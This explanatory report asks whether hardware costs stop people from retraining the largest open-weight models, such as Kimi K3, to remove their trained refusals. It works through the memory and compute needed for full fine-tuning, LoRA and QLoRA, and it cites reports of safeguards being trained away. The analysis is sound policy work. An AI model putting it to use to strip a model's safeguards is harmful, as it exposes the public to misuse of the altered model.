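# Hardware as the remaining barrier to modifying the largest open-weight models

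## Why would size protect an open-weight model from being changed?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States have all published such models, mostly through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The largest now have 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a home computer can hold in its fast memory. Some people think this size makes the models safer, because few people can load one and fewer still can retrain it to do things its developer trained it to refuse. The best evidence on whether hardware really prevents such retraining comes from ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that companies, universities and hobbyists give to open models for harmless reasons.

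### Weights, safeguards and ways to change them

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the numbers that represent the text so far. The recipe produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the recipe again. Everything the model has learned, from French grammar to organic chemistry, is stored in its weights, so anyone with the weights file has the whole model.

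Training sets a model's weights. A computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which way to move each weight to shrink the error, and moves it a little. Training a model from scratch repeats this loop over trillions of tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral spent roughly two months on its Large 4 model with 4,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). Fine-tuning runs the same loop on a finished model, usually for a much shorter time and with far fewer examples, so the scale of the original training is a poor guide to how much computation a change needs.

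Safeguards, meaning here a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, also come from training. A company that runs a chatbot often adds filters, which are separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out, but those stay on the company's servers when someone downloads the weights. Only the trained tendency comes with the download, and its strength varies by model. In Mistral's own tests with malicious requests about computer security, the preview version of Large 4 refused 95 percent, the open-weight version 97 percent, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 94 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51 percent.

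*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral's two versions were separated by three weeks of extra training. That training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent and left its safeguards slightly stronger. Further training can also weaken safeguards, and once the weights are public, the developer cannot control how others train their copies.

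There are several ways to make a change, and they differ a good deal in what they ask of the hardware:

- Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight of the model.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set, the adapter. Beside a large grid of weights it places two narrow ones, whose product has the same shape as the large grid and adds to it. An adapter often has less than one percent as many weights as the model it changes.
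- Weight editing involves no training run. Someone calculates a change directly and writes it into the weights.

Fine-tuning methods also differ in what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of desired answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers and learns from the scores that a program or a person gives them. This is more demanding because the machines have to run the model as well as train it. Mistral spent its three weeks on reinforcement learning.

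Open release normally leads to altered models, meaning copies whose weights someone other than the developer has changed. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, it expressly permitted developers anywhere to download, run and adapt it. The article also cites Hugging Face data from March 2026 showing that models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba had more user-made variants than those of Google and Meta combined. Tools for changing open models exist because a great many people want to change them, nearly all for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

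### How large the open models have become

A GPU works on data in its own fast memory, which is separate from the computer's slower, cheaper host memory. A good gaming card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of GPU memory. Data center cards have several times as much and usually come eight to a server, joined by fast links. Such a server is called a node, and a cluster is many nodes working together. If a model is too large for one GPU, users have to split it across several or keep part of it somewhere slower.

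The space a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how precisely each one is stored. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a billion weights take two gigabytes. Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, a billion weights take half a gigabyte.

The model's design also matters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which 16 work on any one token, plus two that process every token. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, a little under 4 percent. It has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large dense model of 2024, but uses about a quarter as many per token.

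Using only some experts for each token reduces only the arithmetic. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must remain stored or within reach. *Mistral AI*, on systems-analysis.ru, makes this point about Mistral's earlier models of this type. The hardware needed to load the model therefore depends on its total parameter count.

| Model | Weights released | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Approximate download |
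|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | dense | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB at 16 bits |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | mixture-of-experts | 671 billion | 37 billion | 670 GB at 8 bits |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | mixture-of-experts | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 1 TB at 8 bits |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | mixture-of-experts | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 to 1.56 TB at about 4 bits |
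| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | mixture-of-experts | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 0.5 TB at 4 bits, 2 TB at 16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | mixture-of-experts | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB at 4 bits |

Most of the sizes in the last column are the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter, and real files tend to be somewhat larger. For example, some sources list Kimi K3 at 1.4 terabytes and others at 1.56. The sources may be using different units, since 1.56 decimal terabytes are 1.42 binary ones. But 1.4 terabytes is also exactly what 2.8 trillion weights take up at 4 bits each, and the format Moonshot AI uses, MXFP4, needs slightly more. It stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes, and developers commonly keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The larger figure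 is probably the better estimate of the download size.

BNN Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI called Kimi K3 the world's largest open-weight system when it unveiled the model, and nothing larger appears to have followed by early December. Alibaba announced in July that it would open its Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose release TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covered, is the same size as Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. So at least one organization has fine-tuned a model of this size, but that organization built the model and already had the hardware.

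Parameter counts overstate how much harder the largest open-weight models have become to fit on a server. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but its download is not quite twice as large, because Moonshot AI ships its weights at about 4 bits and Meta's full-precision release used 16. GPU memory has also grown. Eight of the 80-gigabyte cards common in 2024 could not hold Meta's 16-bit file, while eight of Nvidia's B300 cards can hold Kimi K3 with room to spare. Dell's page for Kimi K3 lists a server with B300 cards as compatible. Training a model takes more hardware than holding it, but seven times the parameters clearly does not mean seven times as many machines.

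### Where the argument from size comes from

Research teams found in 2023 and 2024 that a single GPU was enough to train away the safeguards of models with up to 70 billion parameters, and by mid-2026 others had reported removing them from a trillion-parameter model. The argument that size protects a model belongs to the period between those findings. The early studies used models that fit on one data-center GPU. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was almost six times as large as the largest of them. Even at 4 bits per weight, it takes about 200 gigabytes, more than any single GPU on sale at the time could hold. Changing it on GPUs alone would require several of them, plus software to divide the work.

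No one had shown that the early results would fail to carry over to larger models, though it was reasonable to suspect they might. The studies stopped at 70 billion parameters, and the lack of experiments above that size is only weak evidence that they would have failed. There was also a technical reason to think the results might carry over, because the total number of weights in a model does not determine how many of them a change has to touch, as the small size of LoRA adapters shows.

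The idea that size protects a model remains appealing partly because there are few alternatives. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly. Without one, it is tempting to count the hardware demands that come with a large model as protection.

### Two views of the obstacle

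One view is that size keeps individuals out, and the facts behind it are hard to dispute. 问舟 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT Home in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, points out that being able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro is far from being able to run it. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and about 1.4 at 4 bits, and a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running the model. Just holding the smaller file would take more than forty of the largest gaming cards.

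That remark is about running a model on a desktop, and 问舟 draws no conclusion about safeguards from it. The safety argument adds two steps. First, training normally needs more memory than running, so a person who cannot run the model cannot retrain it either. Second, the people who cause the most worry, lone attackers and small groups, tend to be the ones with desktops. Both steps are reasonable, but they leave out that a person can use machines without owning them, and that one party can modify the model for everyone else.

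Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, based a reply on the second omission. Writing in July 2026, as Kimi K3 was coming out, Hadley granted that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is beyond an individual with hardware at home, but called this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". The barrier holds only until someone with the means to run the model decides to do so. A safety property in this sense would belong to the model itself and be present in every copy. Size leaves the model's behavior as changeable as before and only limits who can change it.

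Hadley worried more about commercial hosts than about hobbyists. An operator in a permissive country could run an altered model on its own servers and sell access to anyone with an account, and customers would need only a phone. The developer could do nothing about it, because nobody can recall published weights. A company or a government can still cut off access to a closed model after release, since users reach it only through the developer's own service, but the decisions that matter for an open model come before release. Mistral's plan for Large 4 is consistent with this. Franzen describes a testing period of roughly three weeks with developers, security specialists and government authorities before the weights were to be released.

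The argument is narrower than it may sound. Hadley accepted that removing safeguards gets harder as models grow and can damage a model's abilities, and said that nobody outside Moonshot AI knew how well Kimi K3's safeguards would withstand an attempt to remove them. One can also object to the contrast between logistics and safety, because much good security is logistical. Safes, for example, are rated by how long they resist a burglar with tools. But nobody designed a model's size to resist modification or measured how long it does, and the protection weakens as hardware improves while the file stays the same.

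Much of the disagreement is about whether to count the parties who cannot modify a model or those who still can. Suppose a thousand parties can modify a model, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of removing its safeguards and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^1000, or over 99 percent. With a hundred parties it is about 39 percent, and with ten about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and real actors influence one another, so this is not a forecast. But the example shows that hardware requirements can exclude nearly everyone and still leave enough capable parties to make publication likely. Size protects against publication of an altered model only if very few parties can make the change, or if those who can are very unlikely to try.

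### What the barrier consists of

The number of people who can modify the largest open-weight models depends on what stops the others. "Hardware" is a loose name for several obstacles, which may not all disappear at the same time.

Memory is the most obvious barrier. The weights have to be stored somewhere while the model is being changed, and training needs room for other values too. Computation, the amount of arithmetic a change takes, is a separate barrier. A slow machine with enough memory will eventually finish, but a fast one with too little can't start unless its owner finds a way to store part of the model elsewhere. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count mostly affects memory and the active count mostly affects arithmetic, so the two need to be distinguished.

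People can use GPUs without owning them. They can rent them by the hour, universities lend them to students, and managed training services will train a customer's version of an open model on the service's own hardware. Access of this kind is limited by money, availability and whatever the provider checks about its customers. Skill is a separate barrier. Training a very large model requires software that splits it across many GPUs and puts the trained pieces back together, and a person can have the budget for a node without knowing how to use it. A doctoral student in machine learning may know how but lack the budget.

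Finally, somebody has to run the altered model. The person who alters it only has to do so once and can copy the file without limit, but answering requests takes machines for as long as the requests keep coming. Size could therefore restrict the use of an altered model even if it doesn't prevent people from making one, unless a host of the kind Hadley described pays to run it for everyone else.

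## How much memory and computation does a change take?

Full-parameter fine-tuning is the most demanding of the ordinary ways to change a model. Engineers usually budget about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, eight times what the weights take up at 16 bits. Most of the extra bytes hold values that exist only during training, so a change that involves less training, or none, can use much less memory.

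### Where the 16 bytes go

During a training step, the computer runs examples through the model and stores each layer's intermediate results, called activations. It then works backward from the error, using the activations to calculate a gradient for every weight. The gradient measures how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly. A program called the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights.

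The usual optimizer, Adam or its close variant AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight: one of recent gradients, called the momentum, and one of their squares, called the variance. It sets the size of each update by dividing the momentum by the square root of the variance, so a weight moves more when its gradients keep pointing the same way than when they fluctuate. Training has to keep these averages, known as the optimizer state, from one step to the next.

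Most training also uses mixed precision, with 16 bits for the heavy arithmetic and 32 bits for values that build up slowly, because 16-bit rounding can erase small updates. In bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for training, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a weight equals 1 and the update is 0.001, the sum rounds back to 1, and a thousand such updates would leave the weight unchanged. A 32-bit copy of the weights is precise enough to accumulate these updates.

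Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes per parameter for this arrangement:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for the momentum
- 4 bytes for the variance

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up 3 gigabytes, but training it takes at least 24 gigabytes of memory, not counting activations. Training a model with a trillion parameters would take about 16 terabytes.

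*LLM Fine-tuning*, a tutorial for users of the British supercomputer Isambard, gives a figure of about 119 GiB of memory for training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in full. This matches the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, which gives 128 billion bytes, or about 119 GiB. Each of Isambard's GPUs has 96 GiB of memory, so even this small model is too big to train in full on one of them.

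That agreement is between two calculations, since Isambard's figure comes from the same 16 bytes. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured peak of 175 GiB when fine-tuning the same model. The paper divides the 16 bytes slightly differently, with 32-bit gradients and no separate 16-bit weights, but the total is the same. The run therefore used about 56 GiB more than the rule predicts, probably mostly for activations.

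### What activations add

The memory for activations depends on how much text the model processes at once. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that GPT-2 needs about 60 gigabytes for them, twenty times the size of its weights, when it trains on 32 texts of a thousand tokens each. The standard way to reduce this is activation checkpointing, which stores only some of the activations and recalculates the others during the backward pass. It reduced the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but added roughly a third more computation.

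Activations take up a smaller share of memory in the largest models. If the software keeps one checkpoint per layer, the checkpoints take 2 bytes × tokens × layers × hidden size, according to *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liaw and Chen, 2025). The hidden size is how many numbers represent each token between layers. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025). A text of 4,096 tokens therefore needs about 3.6 gigabytes of checkpoints, while the 16-byte rule gives 10.7 terabytes for the model. The dense Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers and a hidden size of 16,384, needs about 17 gigabytes of checkpoints for the same text.

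Long documents or large batches can raise these numbers considerably. Some memory also goes to waste because free space ends up in pieces too small to use. Zhang and Su put this loss at 5 to 30 percent, so a cluster that only just satisfies the rule would probably run out of memory.

### Training a small part of the model

With LoRA, only the adapter needs all 16 bytes per weight. A layer of a model multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a grid of weights W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, called the adapter's two narrow grids A and B and had the layer calculate

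Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The layer behaves as if its weights were W + BA. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

A square grid with DeepSeek-V3's hidden size, 7,168 by 7,168, has 51,380,224 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 7,168 weights each, or 114,688 together, about 0.2 percent of the original. Training the whole grid at 16 bytes per weight would take 822 megabytes. With LoRA, the fixed grid takes 103 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the adapter, with its gradients and optimizer state, takes less than 2 megabytes.

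Most of DeepSeek-V3's weight matrices are not square, and an adapter of a given rank is larger relative to a small matrix than to a large one. The matrices in the model's experts measure 7,168 by 2,048, and a rank-8 adapter for one of them has about 0.5 percent as many weights as the matrix. If adapters throughout a model kept to that proportion, then at 16 bytes per adapter weight they would add only 4 percent to the memory for the fixed 16-bit weights.

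The fixed weights account for nearly all the memory that remains. Each token still has to pass through W, and the backward pass uses W again to carry the error to earlier layers. The machine must either hold these weights in GPU memory or stream them in from somewhere slower as needed. In Hu and colleagues' results on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, LoRA reduced the GPU memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is exactly what 175 billion weights take up at 2 bytes each.

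The LoRA paper's starting figure of 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3 is much lower than the 2.8 terabytes given by the 16-byte rule, so its baseline must have kept less than the full set of values on the GPUs. Measured from 2.8 terabytes, the saving would be eightfold instead of the reported threefold. Isambard's figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama also show a nearly eightfold saving, with LoRA reducing memory from 119 GiB to 16 GiB. Compressing the fixed weights to 4 bits reduces it further, to about 5 GiB.

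### Changing weights without training

After training an adapter, the user can calculate W + BA and save the result in place of W, which gives an ordinary model of the original size. This merge is a simple case of weight editing, and it shows why weight editing needs so little memory. The calculation doesn't measure any error, so it has no gradients, and it happens once instead of over thousands of small steps, so there are no running averages to keep.

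In principle the computer can load one grid, change it, save it and move on to the next. The largest grid in DeepSeek-V3 has 927 million weights, by Zhang and Su's count, and takes up 1.9 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Isambard's tutorial uses a simpler method and loads the whole model at 16 bits to merge the adapter. This briefly uses more memory than the compressed training did, but the difference hardly matters for an 8-billion-parameter model.

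Working out which change to make can take more memory and computation than writing it to the weights. It may require running the whole model on some inputs and examining its activations. But running a model doesn't require gradients or optimizer state either, so weight editing generally needs no more memory than running the model.

### How many machines this takes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the memory of Nvidia's data-center GPUs as 80 gigabytes for the H100, 141 for the H200 and 192 for the B200. The newer B300 has 288. A node of eight GPUs therefore has 0.64, 1.13, 1.54 or 2.30 terabytes. The table shows how many nodes are needed to provide enough GPU memory for each task, not counting activations or wasted memory. The rows for 16-bit and 4-bit weights also approximate the minimum for LoRA, depending on how the software stores the fixed weights.

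| What the GPUs hold | Parameters | Memory | H100 nodes | H200 nodes | B200 nodes | B300 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, 16 bytes each | 405 billion | 6.5 TB | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| | 671 billion | 10.7 TB | 17 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| | 1 trillion | 16 TB | 25 | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| | 2.8 trillion | 45 TB | 70 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 16-bit weights only | 405 billion | 0.81 TB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
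| | 671 billion | 1.34 TB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4-bit weights only | 405 billion | 0.20 TB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 671 billion | 0.34 TB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1 trillion | 0.50 TB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The memory needed to change a model depends more on the method than on the model. Full-parameter fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, takes 6.5 terabytes, while the 16-bit weights of Kimi K3, a model seven times as large, take 5.6. Machines that can fully fine-tune the Llama model could therefore hold Kimi K3's 16-bit weights, with some room for an adapter.

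Some of the smaller memory estimates are optimistic. A single B200 node can hold 1.4 terabytes of weights, but Kimi K3's actual file is probably closer to 1.5 terabytes, which would leave almost no room for anything else. A B300 node would have about 0.8 terabytes left.

Snowflake, a data-management company, faced the memory requirement in the top row of the table when it set out to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on a single node of eight H100s. In the simplest form of multi-GPU training, every GPU keeps its own copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer states, which would take 6.5 terabytes per GPU. Sharding, which Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced in *ZeRO*, divides one copy among the GPUs. With eight GPUs, each would still have to hold 0.8 terabytes, ten times an H100's memory. Snowflake therefore trained a small number of parameters instead.

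### What the rule assumes

Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, published a guide to training all of Llama 3.1 405B, with no adapter, on 64 H100s, which have 5.12 terabytes of GPU memory in total. Under the rule, the job needs 6.48 terabytes, so it should not fit.

In an online discussion of the guide *How to guide on training Llama-405B using PyTorch distributed APIs*, Lambda's representative described training at this size with sharding and CPU offloading, which keeps part of the training data in host memory and moves or processes it there as needed. Sharding divides the total among the GPUs without reducing it, but offloading can place the missing 1.36 terabytes in the servers' ordinary memory. The representative said that throughput drops quite a bit as a result.

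So the rule gives a total, and it becomes a number of GPUs only if all of the total has to be in GPU memory. The total itself also depends on choices that engineers can make differently:

- Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, leave out the separate 32-bit copy of the weights and count 12 bytes per parameter.
- The comparison in *M+Adam* (2026) gives 10 bytes for AdamW with 32-bit weights and 16-bit averages. With 16-bit weights as well, it gives 8. Small updates would then vanish through rounding, so the software rounds up or down at random, with odds that make the result correct on average.
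- Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues store 24 bits per weight and 8 bits for each of Adam's averages, for a total of 7 bytes. If the software also uses each gradient as soon as it is ready and then discards it, the total is 5.

Savings of this kind have worked at full scale. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model with 16-bit averages and saw no loss in performance, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). But it kept the gradients and one copy of the weights at 32 bits, so its total was well above 5 bytes per parameter.

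Peak memory for the 8-billion-parameter Llama also depends heavily on the training setup. In *FORGE*, Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026) kept everything at 16 bits and trained on one short text at a time. Memory peaked at 62 gigabytes, about a third of what Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured with the standard arrangement and a different workload. Using each gradient immediately and then discarding it lowered the peak to 48 gigabytes, and storing the averages at 8 bits lowered it to 35.

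At 12 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B would need 4.9 terabytes of memory and would just fit on Lambda's 64 GPUs without offloading. At 5 bytes, it would need 2.0 terabytes, which is less than a single B300 node has. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model would need 14 terabytes at 5 bytes per parameter, or seven B300 nodes instead of twenty. I calculated the 5-byte figures by multiplying by the number of parameters. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues tested fine-tuning on a model with 8 billion parameters, and their method may cause trouble in one 350 times as large.

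### How long the arithmetic takes

Training takes roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. In the forward pass, each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, because it both carries the error to the previous layer and calculates the weight's gradient. The formula mainly leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the texts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same approximation and puts this omitted part at about 2 percent of the total in pretraining.

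An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each H100 ran at 380 to 430 trillion, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Dion3* (2026), a paper on faster optimizers, describes 40 percent of the peak as typical for mixture-of-experts models of about a trillion parameters. So 400 trillion operations a second, or 4 × 10^14, is a reasonable speed to assume.

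Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on ten million tokens (20,000 examples of 500 tokens each) takes 6 × 37 billion × 10 million operations, or about 2.2 × 10^18. One H100 would need about an hour and a half. The next table lists the single-GPU time, the number of H100s that full-parameter fine-tuning requires for memory alone, and the time that many would take if each worked at the same speed.

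| Model | Active parameters | Operations for 10 million tokens | Time on one H100 | H100s needed for memory | Time on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2.4 × 10^19 | 17 hours | 81 | 12 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 2.2 × 10^18 | 1.5 hours | 135 | 41 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10^18 | 1.3 hours | 200 | 24 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 6.2 × 10^18 | 4.3 hours | 560 | 28 seconds |

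The times in the last column are unrealistic, since loading the model would take much longer, but they show that memory is a far bigger obstacle than computation. One H100 could do the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 in an afternoon, but it has less than 1 percent of the memory that the standard method requires.

DeepSeek's records support the estimate. The company used 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, or 1.8 GPU-hours for ten million tokens. It did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is up to twice as fast, so its GPUs were further from their peak than the estimate assumes. All of the model's fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, took 5,000 of the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train it. A single node could have done that much arithmetic in 26 days if the model and its training data had fit in memory.

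A small project would probably be slower, because large developers' efficiency figures come from carefully tuned software and very large batches. Even then, the Beam team reached only 21 percent of the peak on B300s, though this is still about 470 trillion operations a second because a B300 is so much faster. Ten million tokens is also a modest amount. Isambard's tutorial says that hundreds to low millions of examples are typically enough to change a model's behavior noticeably, and two million examples of 500 tokens would take a hundred times as long. People also rarely get a training run right the first time. LoRA helps a little because it skips the gradients of the fixed weights. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens a second per GPU with LoRA, compared with 32.5 for full-parameter fine-tuning.

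Even so, memory remains a bigger barrier than computation. Yuan and colleagues conclude the same about fine-tuning in general: a single node can handle the computation, but the memory requirements exclude people. This matters for the argument from size because storing part of a model outside GPU memory mostly slows the work, and the computation is short enough to allow for that. A method a hundred times slower than the estimate would still process ten million tokens on one H100 in under a week with DeepSeek-V3, though it would take ten weeks with the dense Llama 3.1 405B.

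## Can a model be trained while its weights stay compressed?

With LoRA, the fixed weights take up nearly all the memory, so compressing them is the obvious way to save more. Since 2023, people have trained adapters on models whose fixed weights stay at 4 or 8 bits. At 4 bits, those weights take about a quarter of the memory they need at 16 bits. For the largest models, that is still more than a terabyte, and the teams that fine-tuned Kimi K3 in July 2026 kept their training copy at 16 bits anyway.

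### How quantization works

Four bits can represent only 16 values. Two common formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, use 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights are small fractions, so the software groups them into blocks and stores a scale for each block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12 and the scale is 0.02, dividing by the scale turns 0.12 into 6, which the format can store exactly. A weight of 0.031 becomes 1.55, which rounds to 1.5 and becomes 0.030 when the software expands the block. A weight of 0.049 becomes 2.45, which rounds to 2 and expands to 0.040, an error of almost a fifth.

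One unusually large weight sets the scale for its whole block, so smaller blocks reduce the number of other weights that lose precision, but they require storing more scales. MXFP4, with blocks of 32 weights, takes 4.25 bits per weight, while NVFP4, with blocks of 16, takes 4.5, according to *QATFactory* (2026). NVFP4 also stores its scales more precisely. MXFP4 scales can only be powers of two, so the largest weight in a block often can't be scaled to exactly 6, the largest value the 4-bit format can represent.

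### QLoRA

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, combined a 4-bit copy of the model with a 16-bit adapter. Their method works like this:

1. The software quantizes the model's weights once, in blocks of 64.
2. In the forward pass, when the calculation reaches a grid of weights, the software expands that grid to 16 bits, multiplies, adds the adapter's contribution and discards the expanded copy.
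3. In the backward pass, it expands the grid again, but it calculates weight gradients only for the adapter.
4. The optimizer updates the adapter. The 4-bit weights never change.

The model is therefore never at 16 bits all at once, and the temporary copies are small.

Training the 4-bit weights directly would fail because 4 bits allow so few values that an ordinary update is almost never large enough to move a weight to the next one. Small updates are lost to rounding in bfloat16 for the same reason, but far less often. The adapter avoids the problem because it stays at 16 bits.

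Dettmers and colleagues also designed a 4-bit format, NF4, for weights that follow a bell curve centered on zero, as a model's weights usually do. Its 16 values are close together near zero and further apart at the edges, so that each value represents about the same number of weights. Storing a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights would add half a bit per weight, so they quantized the scales too, which reduced the addition to 0.127 bits per weight.

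Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion parameters needed more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, or 12 bytes per weight. QLoRA needed less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional card, and trained the model in 24 hours. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the fixed 4-bit weights took up 5,048 megabytes and the adapter's weights took up 26. The fixed weights therefore take up most of the memory even after compression, so the method can save little more. At 4.127 bits per weight, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would still fill about thirty 48-gigabyte cards.

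The loss of accuracy was small. Averaged over four model sizes and two training sets, models trained with NF4 scored 53.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 53.0 for 16-bit LoRA and 52.2 for a plainer 4-bit format. Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning only on smaller models, with up to 3 billion parameters, where it also did about as well.

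Training with compressed weights is reportedly no slower than full 16-bit fine-tuning. That comparison slightly favors the method, since full fine-tuning also has to calculate gradients for every weight. Expanding each compressed grid of weights at least twice per step adds work, so someone with enough memory for 16-bit LoRA would have less reason to use the method.

More recently, *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found no meaningful difference in accuracy between NF4 and 16-bit weights, using reinforcement learning with LoRA on a 32-billion-parameter model and testing on five benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, the NF4 version scored 52.5 percent and the 16-bit version 50.0 percent, averaged over four attempts, a difference of three answers out of 120. In the same set of experiments, full-parameter training at 16 bits lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score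 on this test by 23.6 points, while LoRA, which needs far less memory, left it roughly unchanged.

### Llama 3.1 405B on one node

In 2024, Snowflake applied the same idea to a model six times as large as the largest in the QLoRA paper. Its engineers reduced the memory needed per GPU in steps, toward the 80 gigabytes of an H100.

| Step | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Every GPU keeps a full copy of everything | 6.5 TB |
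| Divide the gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs | 1.4 TB |
| Train only an adapter, of rank 64 | 825 GB |
| Store the fixed weights in 8 bits | 417 GB |
| Divide the fixed weights among the GPUs | 60 GB |
| Add activations and the adapter's training data | about 74 GB |

Dividing the fixed weights among the GPUs made it possible to use a single node. Each GPU stores an eighth of every grid and receives the missing pieces from the other GPUs over the node's fast links just before it needs them.

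Snowflake estimates that the last step adds about 14 gigabytes for a batch of roughly a thousand tokens. It lists 4 gigabytes for activation checkpoints, 3 for the full activations of one layer, 5.5 for the final layer that scores every possible next token, and 4.1 for the adapter. These add up to nearly 17 gigabytes, so the true overall total may have been closer to 77. Either way, almost nothing remained for wasted memory and the software's own needs, so Snowflake offloaded part of the fixed weights to host memory.

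Training on 20 million tokens took about 24 hours on one node and 4 hours on two. Doubling the number of GPUs would normally halve the time, but here it cut the time to a sixth because all the weights fit in the GPU memory of two nodes. Offloading therefore made the single-node run about three times slower, though a day is still not long to wait. Estimating compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens gives a little over 4 hours for one node, so the actual run took almost six times as long as estimated.

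Snowflake checked quality by comparing the training loss (the average error on the training examples) with and without each memory-saving technique, and its account gives no test scores. It also didn't compress the fixed weights below 8 bits. At 4 bits, they would have taken up about 25 gigabytes less on each GPU, and the whole job would have fit without offloading.

### Models that come already compressed

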